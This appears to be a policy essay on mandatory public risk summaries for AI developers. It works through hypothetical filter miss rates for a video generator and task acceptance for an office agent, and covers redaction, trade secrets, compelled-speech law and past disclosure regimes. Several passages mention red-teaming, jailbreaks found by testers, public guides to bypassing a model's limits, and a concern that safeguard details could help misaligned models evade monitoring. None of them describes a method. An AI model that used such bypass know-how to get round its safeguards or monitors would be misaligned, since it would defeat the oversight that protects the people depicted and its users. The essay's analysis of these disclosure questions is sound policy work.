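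| Residual risk | About 800 banned clips a day; range 460 to 1,370 |
| Reasons for release | Estimate below the firm's limit of 1,000 a day; chief executive approved release on 4 March |
| What would reverse the decision | More than 20 misses in a monthly test of 300 new prompts; the firm would stop photo uploads within 24 hours |
| Changes | Version 1.4 had 18 misses in 300; the improvement could be chance |

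The firm estimates from a small trial that 0.1% of requests, or 20,000 a day, are for banned clips. If 4% of those requests succeed, users get 800 banned clips a day.

The range reflects the luck of the draw in a test of 300 prompts. The firm can calculate it with the Wilson interval, a standard formula for a proportion:

(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) ÷ (1 + z²/n)

Here p is the share of misses (0.04), n is the number of prompts (300) and z is 1.96 for a 95% interval. The result is 2.3% to 6.9%, or about 460 to 1,370 clips when multiplied by 20,000. A simpler textbook formula works badly when failures are rare. If the filters had missed nothing, it would give a range of exactly zero, while the Wilson interval would still extend to about 250 banned clips a day.

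The interval covers only the uncertainty from sampling. If 0.2% of requests sought banned clips, twice the firm's estimate, the daily figure would be 1,600. If instead a stricter judge counted 21 misses in the same 300 clips, it would be 1,400. The formula also assumes that the prompts are independent, so 300 small variations on ten ideas would justify much less confidence. A determined user who tries 17 times has an even chance of getting at least one banned clip, if each attempt has an independent 4% chance of success.

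A marketing department might prefer the sentence "Our filters block 96% of banned content." That could describe a test of 25 prompts with one miss, in which case the true miss rate could be anywhere from 0.7% to 19.5%, or about 140 to 3,900 banned clips a day.

The sentence is also inaccurate. With the filters off, the model failed to make a banned clip for 100 of the 300 prompts. The filters therefore stopped 188 of the 200 banned clips it made, or 94%, and the firm credits the filters for the model's failures.

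The sentence also omits the number of clips made each day. With the same filters, the same 96% and the same mix of requests, a service would let through less than one banned clip a day if it made 20,000 clips, and hundreds if it made 20 million.

The full specimen also lets a reader challenge the decision. The firm's estimate of 800 is below its limit of 1,000, but the range extends to 1,370, so the firm can't be confident that it met its own standard. The EU code deals with this uncertainty by requiring a safety margin. The firm could lower the miss rate or test more prompts. With 2,000 prompts and the same 4% miss rate, the range would be about 650 to 990, just within the limit. People who object to any limit above zero could also see which limit the firm chose.

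The firm could repeat the test each month with new prompts and reverse its decision if there are more than 20 misses in 300, which is just above the top of the current range. This is much cheaper than checking a random sample of live clips. If 800 of 20 million clips are banned, that is one in 25,000, so a sample of 10,000 would usually contain none.

### A specimen for the office agent

The laboratory's tests for the office agent are about success as well as failure. Suppose it takes 500 tasks from the work of accounts clerks, and experienced reviewers accept 210 of the agent's results without correction. That is 42%, with a range of 38% to 46%. The summary should break this down by type of task:

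| Type of task | Accepted without correction | Share | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matching invoices | 135 of 150 | 90% | 84% to 94% |
| Weekly sales reports | 45 of 150 | 30% | 23% to 38% |
| Disputes with suppliers | 30 of 200 | 15% | 11% to 21% |
| All tasks | 210 of 500 | 42% | 38% to 46% |

The breakdown is more useful than the total, which depends on the mix of tasks the laboratory chose. If the laboratory had tested 300 invoices, 100 reports and 100 disputes, the same agent would have scored 63%. If a statistical agency picked the tasks, as proposed earlier, a developer could not choose a mix that made the agent look better, or one that lowered its score to keep it below the trigger.

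Customers would also want to know about errors that reviewers miss. Suppose a second reviewer found mistakes in 35 results that the first had been ready to accept. The laboratory wouldn't count these among the 210 accepted results, but it should report them separately, as 7% of tasks. If a customer gave the agent 1,000 tasks a month and its staff checked each result once, as carefully as the first reviewer, they could expect to miss about 70 errors a month (roughly 50 to 100).

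Safeguards for an office agent are mostly limits on what it can do without permission. For example, an agent might send six payments to the wrong supplier in a test with the approval step off, while a reviewer might stop five of them with it on. Customers can often turn such steps off to save time, so the figure without safeguards is an estimate of what could happen if they did.

These results don't show that the agent could replace 42% of clerks, because the 42% is a share of tasks, and tasks differ in length. If clerks spend five minutes matching an invoice, an hour on a report and 45 minutes on a dispute, the accepted tasks account for only 25% of the time they would spend on the whole set. Clerks would also need some of that time to check the agent's work. But a rejected draft may still save a clerk time, which the test doesn't measure.

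The test also leaves out work that nobody wrote down as a task, such as noticing that a long-standing supplier has started invoicing from a new address. What happens to the clerks still depends on their employers. The narrow range of 38% to 46% might make all this seem more certain than it is, so the summary should include a plain-language caveat beside the figure: "This test measures tasks and does not predict job losses."

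The reasons for release would also differ. The laboratory has no limit on successful invoices, so it would explain why it considered the error rate acceptable, perhaps because it requires approval for payments by default. Six months later, it could add what it had learned about which tasks customers hand over completely.

### Length, language and a fixed format

A public summary should fit on two or three pages. McCaslin and colleagues' template for reporting dangerous-capability tests is three pages long, and a summary would cover more harms in less detail. With a cap of about 1,200 words, not counting tables, the summary would take five or six minutes to read. Developers could still publish a thirty-page system card, and the summary could link to the relevant pages.

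The cap would force hard choices about what comes first. All the policy specialists Reuel and colleagues interviewed wanted clear takeaways because they had little time to piece together technical details. The summary should open with three sentences stating the harm most likely to occur, how often the developer expects it, and what would make the company stop. The table would follow, then a short free-text section for anything the template doesn't cover.

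A "plain language" requirement achieves little without a test, because most lawyers believe they already write plainly. A developer could give a draft to ten adults from outside the company and ask them to find those three facts. If three of the ten couldn't, the developer would rewrite the draft. Counts also help, since most people will find "about 800 a day" easier to picture than "a 4% violation rate on adversarial prompts".

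Every developer should use the same headings in the same order and leave none blank. "Not tested" should be a lawful answer, because punishing it would push firms to run a token test and report a reassuring figure. The numbers in the summary should also go into a machine-readable file, as under the FRONTIER Act. The developer should state in a final line whether it removed anything that would affect the conclusions, as in METR's report.

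Smaller firms could reasonably worry about the amount of work. For the video firm's test, someone would have to review 600 clips, 300 with the filters on and 300 with them off. At two minutes each, that is 20 hours of unpleasant work, plus the time to write the prompts and recruit volunteers. The EU code lets small and medium-sized companies give less detail in the Model Report. A public summary could keep all ten headings for everyone and let small firms run smaller tests, since a firm that tested less would have to publish a wider uncertainty range. Firms that release downloadable weights probably shouldn't be allowed smaller tests, because they can't recall the model afterwards.

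The statute should name only the ten fields and the harms. A regulator could write the exact questions and revise them. The experts who led the drafting of the EU code recommended regular reviews, for example every two years. Media generators change quickly, so yearly reviews would be safer.

### Would a template produce empty compliance?

Mandatory summaries could become a routine form, with compliance officers copying last year's answers and lawyers removing anything specific, until the published documents are nearly identical. Brundage and colleagues fear that audits could become a "checkbox exercise", and Charnock and colleagues concede that developers could treat any proposed standard as a ceiling. A template might even make the best developers' reports worse. In its o3 report, OpenAI clearly explained why it had changed another laboratory test to use open-ended questions, although no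 law required this. A company with a form to complete might have left that explanation out.

How much firms rely on stock answers depends largely on the questions. A firm can answer "Describe your approach to preventing misuse" with the same paragraph every year, but the answer to "How many of the 300 prompts produced a banned clip?" changes with each model, and a figure that never changed would look suspicious. Seven or eight of the ten fields require dates, names, counts or limits. The field for the reasons for release is the most vulnerable to stock phrases, so it should require a numerical limit where possible and the title of the person who approved the release.

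The risk that a shared format becomes a ceiling on disclosure seems real but manageable. The field on changes would show if a developer had dropped a test it used to publish, and companies that compete on trust could still publish more. Reed and colleagues found that each of the three reports included useful details that the others lacked, and that for any given test developers reported far less than the best current practice. A shared format would probably improve the typical summary more than it weakened the best one. Reuel and colleagues note that documentation based on manual forms has had little uptake because it takes effort and duplicates other records, so they extract information from existing sources. A legal duty solves the uptake problem, but it would be sensible to let developers fill the fields automatically from their own test records.

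A summary can follow a template perfectly and still describe poor tests. A firm could, for example, write 300 weak prompts and report no misses. McCaslin and colleagues state that their standard covers the quality of reporting, not of the underlying tests, and they cite Volkswagen's manipulation of emissions tests as a warning of how companies can abuse evidence.

The best protection is for outsiders to repeat the test on the live product. Suppose a journalist recruits volunteers, writes 300 prompts of her own and gets 30 banned clips. Her rate is 10%, with a range of 7.1% to 13.9%, which doesn't overlap with the firm's range of 2.3% to 6.9%. The firm would then have to explain whether its prompts were too easy or its filters have got worse.

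She might also have broken the firm's terms of use, and the firm could close her account or sue her. Signatories to the EU code promise not to retaliate, legally or technically, against independent evaluators who follow certain rules, such as not disrupting the service and giving the company up to 30 business days before publishing. A law on public summaries should similarly protect anyone who tests a published figure in good faith. Checking the office agent would be harder, since a customer's invoices differ from the laboratory's. But a few hundred customers comparing their own acceptance rates would soon notice if a claimed 90% was closer to 60%.

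## What developers may withhold and what the state may compel

Some of the material behind a summary shouldn't be public. Describing how testers got past a nudity filter, for example, would help other people do the same. Companies will also want to leave out information that could help rivals or make the company look bad. A law on public summaries has to distinguish between these reasons. In the United States, it also has to respect the First Amendment, which limits what the government can make a company say.

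### Redaction rules

SB 53 lets a developer redact a published document only where this is necessary to protect its trade secrets, its cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with another law. Under the text reproduced by Counsel Stack, the developer must describe the character of each redaction and justify it, as far as it can without revealing what it is protecting. It must also keep the unredacted information for five years.

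The video firm could comply with a note such as: "We removed two paragraphs on the wording of prompts that passed our nudity filter, because readers could copy the prompts. The failure rates are complete." Such a note is easy to write, and readers would learn from it that the missing paragraphs wouldn't change the figures.

SB 53's redaction rule has two gaps. First, it doesn't require the developer to send the unredacted text to anyone, so an official would have to suspect a bad redaction before asking to see the original. Second, developers have to explain only redactions, and a summary leaves out almost all of the assessment without redacting it. A developer that writes "we tested for cyberattacks and found the risk acceptable" has redacted nothing, so it doesn't have to explain what it left out. Requiring summaries to use fixed fields would largely solve the second problem, because readers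 could see which fields were empty.

The federal FRONTIER Act would deal with the first gap. Under the U.S. House of Representatives text, a developer that redacts a document must send the Under Secretary for AI Security an unredacted copy, and the Under Secretary may set standards for the justifications. The company's annual auditor could also see the unredacted versions. (The bill is muddled about the auditor's own report. One clause gives the Under Secretary a redacted copy, while the general rule on redactions seems to call for a full one.)

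The bill is looser than SB 53 in other respects. It doesn't require redactions to be necessary, and it also allows them to protect the developer's "risk-prevention mechanisms". A filter is a risk-prevention mechanism, so the video firm could argue that it may redact the filter's miss rate, the figure that matters most to the people in the clips.

The EU's code also lets developers remove details from the public summary to protect safeguards and commercial information, but the AI Office already has the full report. The code places that report under the confidentiality rules in Article 78 of the AI Act.

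A new law could combine California's necessity test with the federal bill's provision for giving officials an unredacted copy. The main argument against sending the copy is that one government office would hold working attack methods for every major product, making it an obvious target for hackers. The federal bill limits access to incident reports and internal-use summaries to staff with a specific need to know. That limit should also cover the unredacted copies, but on a plain reading it doesn't.

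### Reporting a rate without the method

Test results help an abuser most when they include the method. They also help if they show which kinds of request a filter handles badly or what behaviour gets an account flagged. An overall failure rate is much less useful.

Suppose the video firm's 300 test prompts fall into ten groups of 30, each using a different approach, and 9 of the 12 misses come from one group. The overall rate is 4%, so someone choosing prompts at random would need about 25 attempts per banned clip. In the weak group the rate is 30%, so they would need only about three. Publishing the breakdown by approach would show people which one works best. The public summary should therefore give one rate for each harm, and the regulator should get the breakdown.

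OpenAI's card for GPT-5.3-Codex already does something similar, since it counts the universal jailbreaks that testers found without explaining how any of them worked.

Charnock and colleagues also favour sharing details of internal safeguards only with regulators and trusted outsiders, because they worry that the details could help both human adversaries and misaligned models. They give evidence that this limited sharing improves the safeguards. A METR employee spent three weeks attacking some of Anthropic's internal monitoring and security systems and found several new vulnerabilities. British and American government testers used access to non-public classifiers at Anthropic and OpenAI to find jailbreaks, and the companies then strengthened their defences.

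Even a bare rate helps abusers choose a service. If the reported rate is 4% for one video generator and 0.5% for another, an abuser needs about 25 attempts per banned clip on the first and about 200 on the second. But people who want such clips already share information, as the openly circulating guides to bypassing Grok's limits suggest, while customers, journalists and regulators don't know which service is weaker.

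The objection is also weaker when the firm publishes the summary on release day, because a firm that thinks its failure rate is too dangerous to publish can fix the filter before then. If it releases the model anyway, it has decided that the failures are acceptable for the public, so it's hard to see why the public shouldn't know how common they are.

Weaknesses found after release are different because the product is already in use. It would be reasonable for developers to tell the regulator at once and the public after the repair or a fixed period, whichever comes first. The EU code's 30 business days for independent evaluators could serve as that period.

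The case for withholding some of the numbers too is stronger for biological weapons and other catastrophic risks, because a single successful attack could be catastrophic and a score on a narrow topic might show attackers where a model is useful. A developer could publish whether the model fell above or below its danger threshold and give the detailed results to officials. Applying that exception to sexual deepfakes would let firms go back to phrases like "low violation rates" instead of publishing the rates themselves.

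### Commercial secrets

Companies will more often argue that a figure is valuable to competitors. The closest test of this argument is xAI's lawsuit against AB 2013, a California law that since January 2026 has required developers of generative AI to post a summary of their training data. According to The Volokh Conspiracy's *California AI Model Training Disclosure Law Likely Doesn't Violate First Amendment* (2026), the summary must address twelve topics, including the sources or owners of the datasets, whether the developer bought or licensed them, and whether they contain personal information.

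xAI claimed that its data sources, the size of its datasets and its methods of cleaning data were all trade secrets, and that disclosure would reduce their value to zero. A news report carried by SoylentNews quotes the company's example: if OpenAI discovered that xAI was training on an important dataset it lacked, it would almost certainly acquire that dataset.

In early March Judge Jesus Bernal refused to block the law while the case continued. He accepted that datasets could be trade secrets in principle but found that xAI had offered "frequent abstractions and hypotheticals" instead of showing how its own datasets were distinctive. Mondaq's *When Courts Become The Regulator* (2026) points out that OpenAI and Anthropic had already posted their summaries without apparent difficulty. Their disclosures should make judges sceptical of general claims that the summaries would expose trade secrets,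 but they don't prove xAI wrong, since a rival with ordinary datasets would have less to hide.

xAI's example is plausible because a rival can copy an ingredient. It can't copy a failure rate. If the video firm reports that 4% of banned requests succeed, another company learns only that it has a better or worse filter. It could learn the same by buying a subscription and running its own tests, so the firm would struggle to call the figure a secret. The same goes for the office agent's success rates on invoices.

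Usage volume is a better candidate. A rival that knew the video firm made exactly 20 million clips a day could repeat the earlier arithmetic, find that the firm needed about 9,300 chips and estimate its costs. If the firm published only a band of 10 to 30 million, the rival could narrow the number of chips only to between 4,600 and 13,900. AB 2013 sets a precedent by allowing developers to give the number of data points in general ranges. The regulator should fix the bands in advance so that firms can't choose ones that make them look better.

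However, a band hides the volume only if the rest of the summary doesn't reveal it. Suppose the firm reports 800 banned clips getting past the filter each day, a 4% miss rate and banned requests at 0.1% of the total. Anyone can divide 800 by 0.04 and then by 0.001 to get the volume, 20 million requests a day. The firm would have to report the number of banned clips as a range too. That range would run from 230 to 2,070 a day if it reflected both the volume band and the uncertainty of a 300-prompt test.

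Nobody could tell from so wide a range whether the firm had met its own limit of 1,000 banned clips a day. The law could let firms publish ranges only if they also send the regulator the exact volume and state publicly whether their estimate was below the limit. A firm that misreported this would then be making a false public statement about a number officials already had.

Developers have the strongest case for withholding forecasts of job losses, because these start from sales forecasts. A laboratory that published how many clerks it expected the office agent to reach would reveal its expected sales to competitors. If it published the forecast without that estimate, nobody could check the forecast. The agent's running cost, which the earlier trigger for work models relies on, is also sensitive, but officials could receive it privately and the public could see the price customers pay.

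xAI also raised a claim under the Fifth Amendment, which requires the government to compensate people when it takes their property. Trade secrets can count as property, so forcing a company to publish one could be a taking even if the government has a good reason. According to Mondaq, AB 2013 is more open to this argument because it covers systems that developers released before California enacted it, when they had no notice of the duty. A law on risk summaries can avoid most of the problem by applying only to releases and updates after it takes effect.

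### When a required report is compelled speech

The First Amendment restricts laws that compel speech as well as laws that silence it, and it protects companies too. How much a state may require depends largely on how a court classifies the speech. For most speech, the court applies strict scrutiny, under which the law must be narrowly tailored to serve a compelling interest, and few laws pass. For commercial speech, which broadly means speech connected with buying and selling, the court usually applies intermediate scrutiny, under which the law must directly advance a substantial state interest without going much further than necessary. A more lenient test, named after the Supreme Court's 1985 *Zauderer* decision, can apply to factual, uncontroversial disclosures.

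On 9 November 2026 the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers California, applied these tests to two climate laws in *Chamber of Commerce v. Sanchez*. The rulings read almost like instructions for drafting an AI summary. One law, SB 253, requires companies with more than $1 billion in revenue to report greenhouse gas emissions in three categories:

- Scope 1, from sources the company owns or controls
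- Scope 2, from the electricity, heating and cooling it buys
- Scope 3, from suppliers, customers and others it doesn't control

The other law, SB 261, requires companies with more than $500 million in revenue to report on the financial risks they face from climate change.

The court found the Scope 1 and 2 reporting requirements likely constitutional. WilmerHale's *Ninth Circuit Allows SB 253 Scope 1 and 2 Reporting to Proceed* (2026) quotes the majority's reasoning that the disclosures are facts about a company's own operations that bear on investment, and that they "function like product warnings in capital markets". No company had to accept blame, treat its emissions as a moral matter or endorse the state's climate policy. The court contrasted these requirements with laws that judges had subjected to strict scrutiny in other recent cases.

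The Scope 3 requirement likely fails because it concerns other people's conduct, and the court didn't consider such disclosures commercial speech. Morrison Foerster's *Ninth Circuit Leaves Core California Emissions Disclosures in Place* (2026) explains that companies would have had to collect data from suppliers or rely on industry averages, and the court thought neither accurate enough. SB 261 likely fails because companies would have to predict future legislation, lawsuits and damage to their reputation, and judge how climate change should affect their strategy. The court called these "subjective ideological assessments".

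The classification largely decided the outcome. The challengers argued that California could have produced its own emissions estimates. The court rejected this argument for Scope 1 and 2, but it applied strict scrutiny to Scope 3 and counted the same alternative against the state. If a judge applied strict scrutiny to a media summary, the video firm could similarly argue that officials should buy a subscription and test the filters themselves.

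These are preliminary rulings, and the decision was 2–1. According to National Law Review's *Ninth Circuit Limits California Climate Disclosure Laws* (2026), Judge Mark Bennett would have blocked all of SB 253, since in his view emissions figures don't become commercial speech merely because investors might find them useful. The parties had until 23 November to ask for a rehearing, and the Supreme Court could take the case. The Ninth Circuit's rulings don't bind federal courts in New York or Illinois.

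Judge Bernal's order on AB 2013 helps the state for now. He found the law likely compels only commercial speech, because people can use facts about training data to choose between models. xAI had argued that California was targeting training data to influence the viewpoints of the company's models, and had quoted a complaint about biased data as support. In a passage reproduced by The Volokh Conspiracy, Bernal answered that the complaint came from a union federation that backed the bill, and that the statute contained nothing like it. Sponsors of a law on media summaries should therefore avoid denouncing deepfakes in its text.

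xAI has appealed. California told the Ninth Circuit that the law serves "an important governmental interest" in transparency, as Weld (2026), in *Calif. Tells 9th Circ. AI Disclosure Law Helps Consumers*, reported in July. The judges heard argument on 18 November and had published no decision ten days later, according to Popular AI (2026), in *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?*. Their decision will probably be the best guide to how this court treats AI disclosures in particular.

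### Which parts of a summary are exposed

A test result looks most like Scope 1. The video firm runs its own model on its own prompts and counts the banned clips it produces, and customers can use the number. A challenger would argue that the count isn't purely factual, because someone had to define a banned clip, and that a company forced to publish the state's measure of its product might think it misleading. A free-text section where the firm can explain why it disagrees makes this complaint much weaker.

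A requirement to report the number of banned clips people make on the firm's servers is somewhat more open to challenge, since that number depends on what users ask for. But the firm's own machines make the clips, so the comparison with emissions from a company's own chimney still seems fair. The comparison fails for downloadable weights, because a developer that had to estimate what strangers do with their copies would be in much the same position as a company reporting Scope 3 emissions.

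Disclosure is harder to require for lawful but harmful media than for illegal images. A statute can define a sexual deepfake of a person who hasn't consented, and a tester can count how many a model produces. Political deception is harder to define and count because it is difficult to separate from satire and ordinary campaigning, both of which the First Amendment protects. If the state asked a developer how far its model might damage public debate, the developer would have to predict the future and take a position on a politically contested subject, as under SB 261. A warning that a product may produce harmful opinions also isn't much like one about faulty brakes, which weakens any argument that the state is only requiring a product warning.

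A media summary has another weakness. Judge Bernal's reasoning was about people choosing between models, but the people a deepfake harms usually aren't customers of the company whose model made it. The Ninth Circuit accepted reducing emissions as a substantial interest alongside informing investors, so a state can probably rely on preventing harm to others once the summary counts as commercial speech. To establish that it does, the state should show how customers would use the summary. For example, someone deciding whether to upload family photos to a video app has a good reason to want its failure rate.

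A forecast of job losses has nearly every feature the court disliked. It is a prediction about a politically contested subject, and it depends on decisions by employers the developer doesn't control. The developer would have to rely on third-party data or guesswork. The best counterargument is that some developers sell their agents by promising savings on staff, which ties the subject to a sale. That would support requiring a company to publish the evidence for its own advertising, but not a forecast for the whole country.

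The field for the developer's reasons for release also needs care, because asking for a justification invites the kind of judgment that got SB 261 blocked. The entries in the video firm's specimen are safer because they record what the company did.

The summaries SB 53 requires mix fact and prediction. They concern forecasts of catastrophe, but the developer is reporting assessments it has already carried out under a framework it wrote itself, so the state isn't dictating the conclusions. A court might still treat the summaries as predictions about a contested subject. Lawmakers who replace the developer's framework with a standard list of harms, as a media law would have to, lose part of this defence. They can compensate by describing outputs neutrally and asking for counts.

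| Exposed question | Resembles | Safer question |
|---|---|---|
| How much could the model damage public debate? | SB 261's judgments on a contested subject | How many of 300 prompts naming a politician produced a recognisable likeness? |
| Why are the remaining risks acceptable? | SB 261's judgments about strategy | What limit did the company set, what did it estimate, and who approved the release? |
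| How much harm will downloaded copies cause? | Scope 3 | How often did the model produce banned clips with its filters off? |
| How many jobs will the model eliminate? | Scope 3 and SB 261 | What share of sampled tasks did reviewers accept without correction? |

The legally safer questions produce less useful answers. A count of recognisable politicians doesn't show whether anyone was deceived, and naming an approver doesn't show whether the approver had good reasons. Moving the harder questions into the private report to a regulator might not solve the legal problem, because the company would still have to write the answers. For jobs, at least, the alternative the court suggested for Scope 3 emissions is also the better policy, because a statistical agency can produce estimates that no developer could.

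Lawmakers should also plan for a court to strike down part of the law. The Ninth Circuit sent SB 253 back to the trial court to decide whether the Scope 3 requirement can be severed from the rest. WilmerHale warns that all of SB 253 could be struck down if it can't, although the statute has a severability clause. A law on AI summaries should have one too, and it should put test results, political media and labour questions in separate sections that each make sense alone.

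The evidence a state collects before it legislates also matters. The court credited studies that found emissions fell by roughly 7% to 8% where governments required Scope 1 and 2 reports. But as Morrison Foerster recounts, it rejected California's claim to be preventing misleading speech, because the record didn't show that companies that talked about climate change routinely misled people. A legislature would need examples to support a claim that AI developers mislead the public about their filters, and some reason to think publication will reduce deepfakes if it makes that claim.

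## Whether compulsory publication changes what developers do

The claim that publication will reduce deepfakes, or any other harm, depends on four premises:

- outsiders lack information that developers have
- developers won't publish enough of it voluntarily
- someone reads what they publish and can use it
- developers act differently as a result

A video-generation firm can look up how often its filters fail, while outsiders would have to write hundreds of prompts to find out.

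There is also good evidence that developers publish too little when left alone. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer et al., 2025) cites the 2024 Foundation Model Transparency Index, in which 14 major developers scored an average of 47% for transparency about risks, 31% for transparency about what they did to reduce them, and 15% for transparency about their models' effects after release. Companies in other industries have done worse. In the 1950s, tobacco companies publicly stressed uncertainty about whether smoking was harmful while privately funding research that confirmed it was. ExxonMobil's researchers predicted global warming fairly accurately while the company called such projections speculative.

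AI developers have been more open than tobacco and oil companies in some respects. OpenAI, for example, chose to publish the number of successful attacks on its own safeguards. But few companies write system cards like OpenAI's, and the tobacco and oil companies hid the most information when the news was worst.

It is much less certain that people use published risk information or that companies change because of it. The best evidence comes from laws that already force companies to publish.

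### New York's hiring audits

New York City already requires something close to a mandatory public summary. Since July 2023 it has enforced Local Law 144, which requires employers that use certain automated tools for hiring or promotion to commission an independent bias audit every year, post the results on their websites and tell applicants about the tool. The audits report an "impact ratio". If a tool advances 50 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women, the ratio for women is 40% divided by 50%, or 0.8. Federal agencies generally treat a ratio below 0.8 as evidence of possible discrimination, but the city's law sets no minimum.

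For *Null Compliance* (2024), 155 students searched for employers' audits and notices to applicants as a job applicant might, spending up to 30 minutes on each employer. The researchers found audits posted by 18 of the 391 employers and notices posted by 13. For *Auditing the Audits* (2025), Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues spent hundreds of hours on a wider search and had found 116 audits in 44 reports by November 2024. They found audits for about 2% of Fortune 500 companies, although more than 98% of those companies used applicant-tracking software, according to an industry report.

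These figures don't prove that the other employers broke the law. The law covers tracking software only if its output outweighs every other factor or can override people's judgement, and each employer decides whether its own software meets that test. Of the 26 employers that answered the students' research team, 23 said the law didn't apply to them. The researchers use the term "null compliance" for this situation, in which an outsider who finds no audit can't tell whether an employer is exempt or breaking the law.

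A media law would have the same problem if each firm decided privately whether its model passed the likeness test. One remedy is to require every firm that offers a media generator to the public to file an entry in the register, even if only to claim an exemption and give the reason. Failing to file would then be a breach, and anyone could challenge a doubtful claim.

The audits that employers published look suspiciously good. Only nine of 386 impact ratios were below 0.8. Yet auditors interviewed for a companion study thought that many tools on the market, perhaps most, would score below 0.8, and some had clients who paid for an audit and then didn't post it. One employer posted an audit with ratios below 0.8 for two groups and later took it down.

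Employers had a reason not to publish their results, because a bad ratio could help an applicant or a federal agency bring a discrimination case. The maximum penalty under the city's law, by contrast, is $1,500 a day for each violation, or about $550,000 a year. The city acts on complaints, and the researchers knew of none. Hilke Schellmann, a journalism professor who has written a book on AI in hiring, called the law "absolutely toothless" in comments to SHRM, an association for human resources managers.

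If the only penalty for not publishing were a single fine of up to $1 million, the video firm's lawyers might also advise paying it, because disclosing a 10% miss rate might help someone shown in a deepfake sue. The FRONTIER Act's daily penalty would change that advice, since 90 days without publishing could cost the firm more than it earns in a year.

A published ratio of selection rates can mislead if it leaves out applicants whose sex or race is unknown. Gerchick and colleagues found that employers often lacked this data, and that many tools' ratios could fall below 0.8 once the missing people were counted. Suppose a tool advances 50 of 100 men and 42 of 100 women, a ratio of 0.84. Another 50 applicants didn't state their sex, and the tool advanced 15 of them. If they were all women, the true ratio is 0.76. A developer could produce the same effect by leaving out clips that its reviewers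 found hard to classify, so a summary should state how many results the developer excluded.

Some employers replaced one year's audit with the next at the same web address, and one audit disappeared before the researchers had saved a proper copy. A public register would need to keep every version for anyone to be able to check whether a developer's filters had got worse.

The law did change one employer's behaviour. The employer told the researchers that it used automated tools elsewhere but had stopped using them for jobs in New York. That might protect applicants in the city, or it might mean only that the employer found it easier to avoid the audit than to do it.

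### Risk reports from the largest platforms

The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) has produced a larger body of evidence, in the annual risk reports that X and the other largest platforms must publish. An independent auditor also examines each platform. According to *Doing Audits Right* (2025), a platform must correct any deficiencies the auditor finds, document what it did and be evaluated again.

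Nineteen services finished their assessments by the end of summer 2023, according to Tech Policy Press' *What to Do with the Long-Awaited DSA Systemic Risk Assessments*, but the first reports came out only in November 2024. Albert's *DSA risk assessment reports* (2024) noted that the reports had already raised questions about timing, redactions and inconsistent formats. A report published more than a year after the assessment can't help anyone decide whether to use a new feature.

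The DSA Civil Society Coordination Group's *Initial Analysis on the First Round of Risk Assessments Reports* (2025) covers reports from Google, Meta, TikTok and X. The group gave Google some credit for openly considering whether YouTube's design could make children behave addictively and for listing countermeasures such as break reminders. But it criticized both Google's report and the auditor's for not explaining how anyone had checked that the reminders worked. KGI, a research institute at Georgetown University, made the same criticism and called for consistent measures.

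Other reports were weaker. Facebook's report used the term "problematic use" once in 95 pages. X named heavy use as a risk for depression and self-harm, then offered its ban on posts that encourage suicide as a remedy, which does not address heavy use.

These reviewers can be expected to be critical because they want tougher enforcement, but the gaps they describe are easy to verify. Liberties' *A Critical Look at the DSA’s First Risk Assessments*, which focuses on elections and public debate, also found serious gaps. More worryingly, the reports don't seem to have improved much with practice. ECNL's *Five critical lessons from three years of DSA risk assessments* (2026) reviews reports by five platforms from 2023 to 2025 and concludes that the reports, in their current form, are unlikely to give outside organisations meaningful insight into how platforms reduce risks.

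The DSA also requires platforms to publish far more detailed data, by sending a statement of reasons for each moderation decision, such as deleting a post, to a public database. Tessa, Shahi and colleagues (2026), in *When Transparency Falls Short*, analysed 1.58 billion of these statements from eight social networks over eight months around the 2024 European Parliament elections. Several of the companies had described special election measures in their risk reports, and TikTok had introduced new automatic ones. Yet the platforms' reported enforcement patterns didn't change significantly around the vote.

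Tessa and colleagues can't tell whether the platforms did little or the structure of the database hid what they did. Either explanation weakens the case for disclosure. More than six million records a day weren't enough to settle the question, because nobody had designed the records to answer it. A developer that published every test log from the office agent could leave its customers similarly uninformed. An acceptance rate for each type of task would be more useful to them.

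The platform reports gave critics a baseline for judging two later policy changes, but publication didn't prevent either one. In their risk reports, X had cited its blocking feature as protection against gender-based violence, and Meta had said it had strong policies to protect women from abuse. In 2024 X changed the feature so that blocked accounts could still see a user's public posts, and in January 2025 Meta loosened its rules on hateful conduct. The coordination group asked the European Commission to investigate both changes.

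### Who reads a summary, and what they can do

Sceptics of mandatory disclosures argue that ordinary people don't read them, don't understand them or have no real choice once they do. The research reviewed in *Null Compliance* gives this view plenty of support. At best, notices help some people in some circumstances, and they can backfire. Reading all the privacy information that companies expect people to read would take each person hundreds of hours a year.

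The New York students were trained, given a clear task and offered extra credit, but they often failed to find the documents after clicking through an average of 17 pages for notices and 19 for audits. None of the 13 distinct audit reports explained its figures well enough to help an applicant decide whether to apply. A job applicant also has little power, since refusing to apply hurts her more than it hurts the employer.

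A risk summary for a video generator would probably work no better with most users, and it would give no choice to people who appear in deepfakes without having used the app.

The usual reply is that users don't have to read the summaries, because a few expert readers can act for them. Suppose the video firm sells its model to ten app companies with 30 million users between them. If its miss rate is 4% and a rival's is 0.5%, their purchasing managers might care a great deal, because the banned clips would appear under the companies' brands. An insurer could charge the firm more, and a journalist could test the claim.

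There is some evidence for this. The coordination group and the other reviewers read the platform reports although no law required them to, and the press covered their findings. Kroet (2025), for example, reported the group's main complaint for Euronews. According to Scott (2025), in *Assessing What an EU Report Says About Systemic Risks*, the Commission and national authorities also spent a year going through the reports and audits to identify the most prominent and recurrent risks. Bommasani and colleagues argue that laws should often favour disclosure to the public, because citizens, journalists and academics are often the first to spot a technology's harms.

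The assumption that someone reads the reports holds up better than sceptics expect, but readers can do little with them. An insurer can't set a premium from a sentence about a platform's commitment to safety, and a campaign group that spots a broken promise can only complain to someone with more power. To work, disclosure needs a figure that experts can compare and readers who can penalise poor results. Restaurant hygiene grades provide both, because a diner can read the grade in the window at a glance and eat elsewhere.

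Emissions reporting is the most encouraging precedent, because the Ninth Circuit credited studies that found falling emissions. Governments that required the reports may also have pressed companies in other ways, so reporting might not account for the whole decline. But a company's annual emissions figure, which measures its own conduct in the same units other companies use, is much more like a filter's miss rate than a platform's risk report is.

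| | New York hiring audits | EU platform risk reports | SB 53 reports | Proposed media summary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comparable figure | Impact ratio, often with missing data | None | None | Miss rate for each harm |
| Readers who could act | Job applicants, if they find the audit | Regulators | Attorney General, business customers | Regulator, business customers |
| Independent check | Auditor hired by the employer | Independent auditor | None required | Outsiders can repeat the test |
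| Penalty | Up to $1,500 per violation per day | Commission fines | Up to $1 million per violation, large developers only | Should grow with each day of silence |

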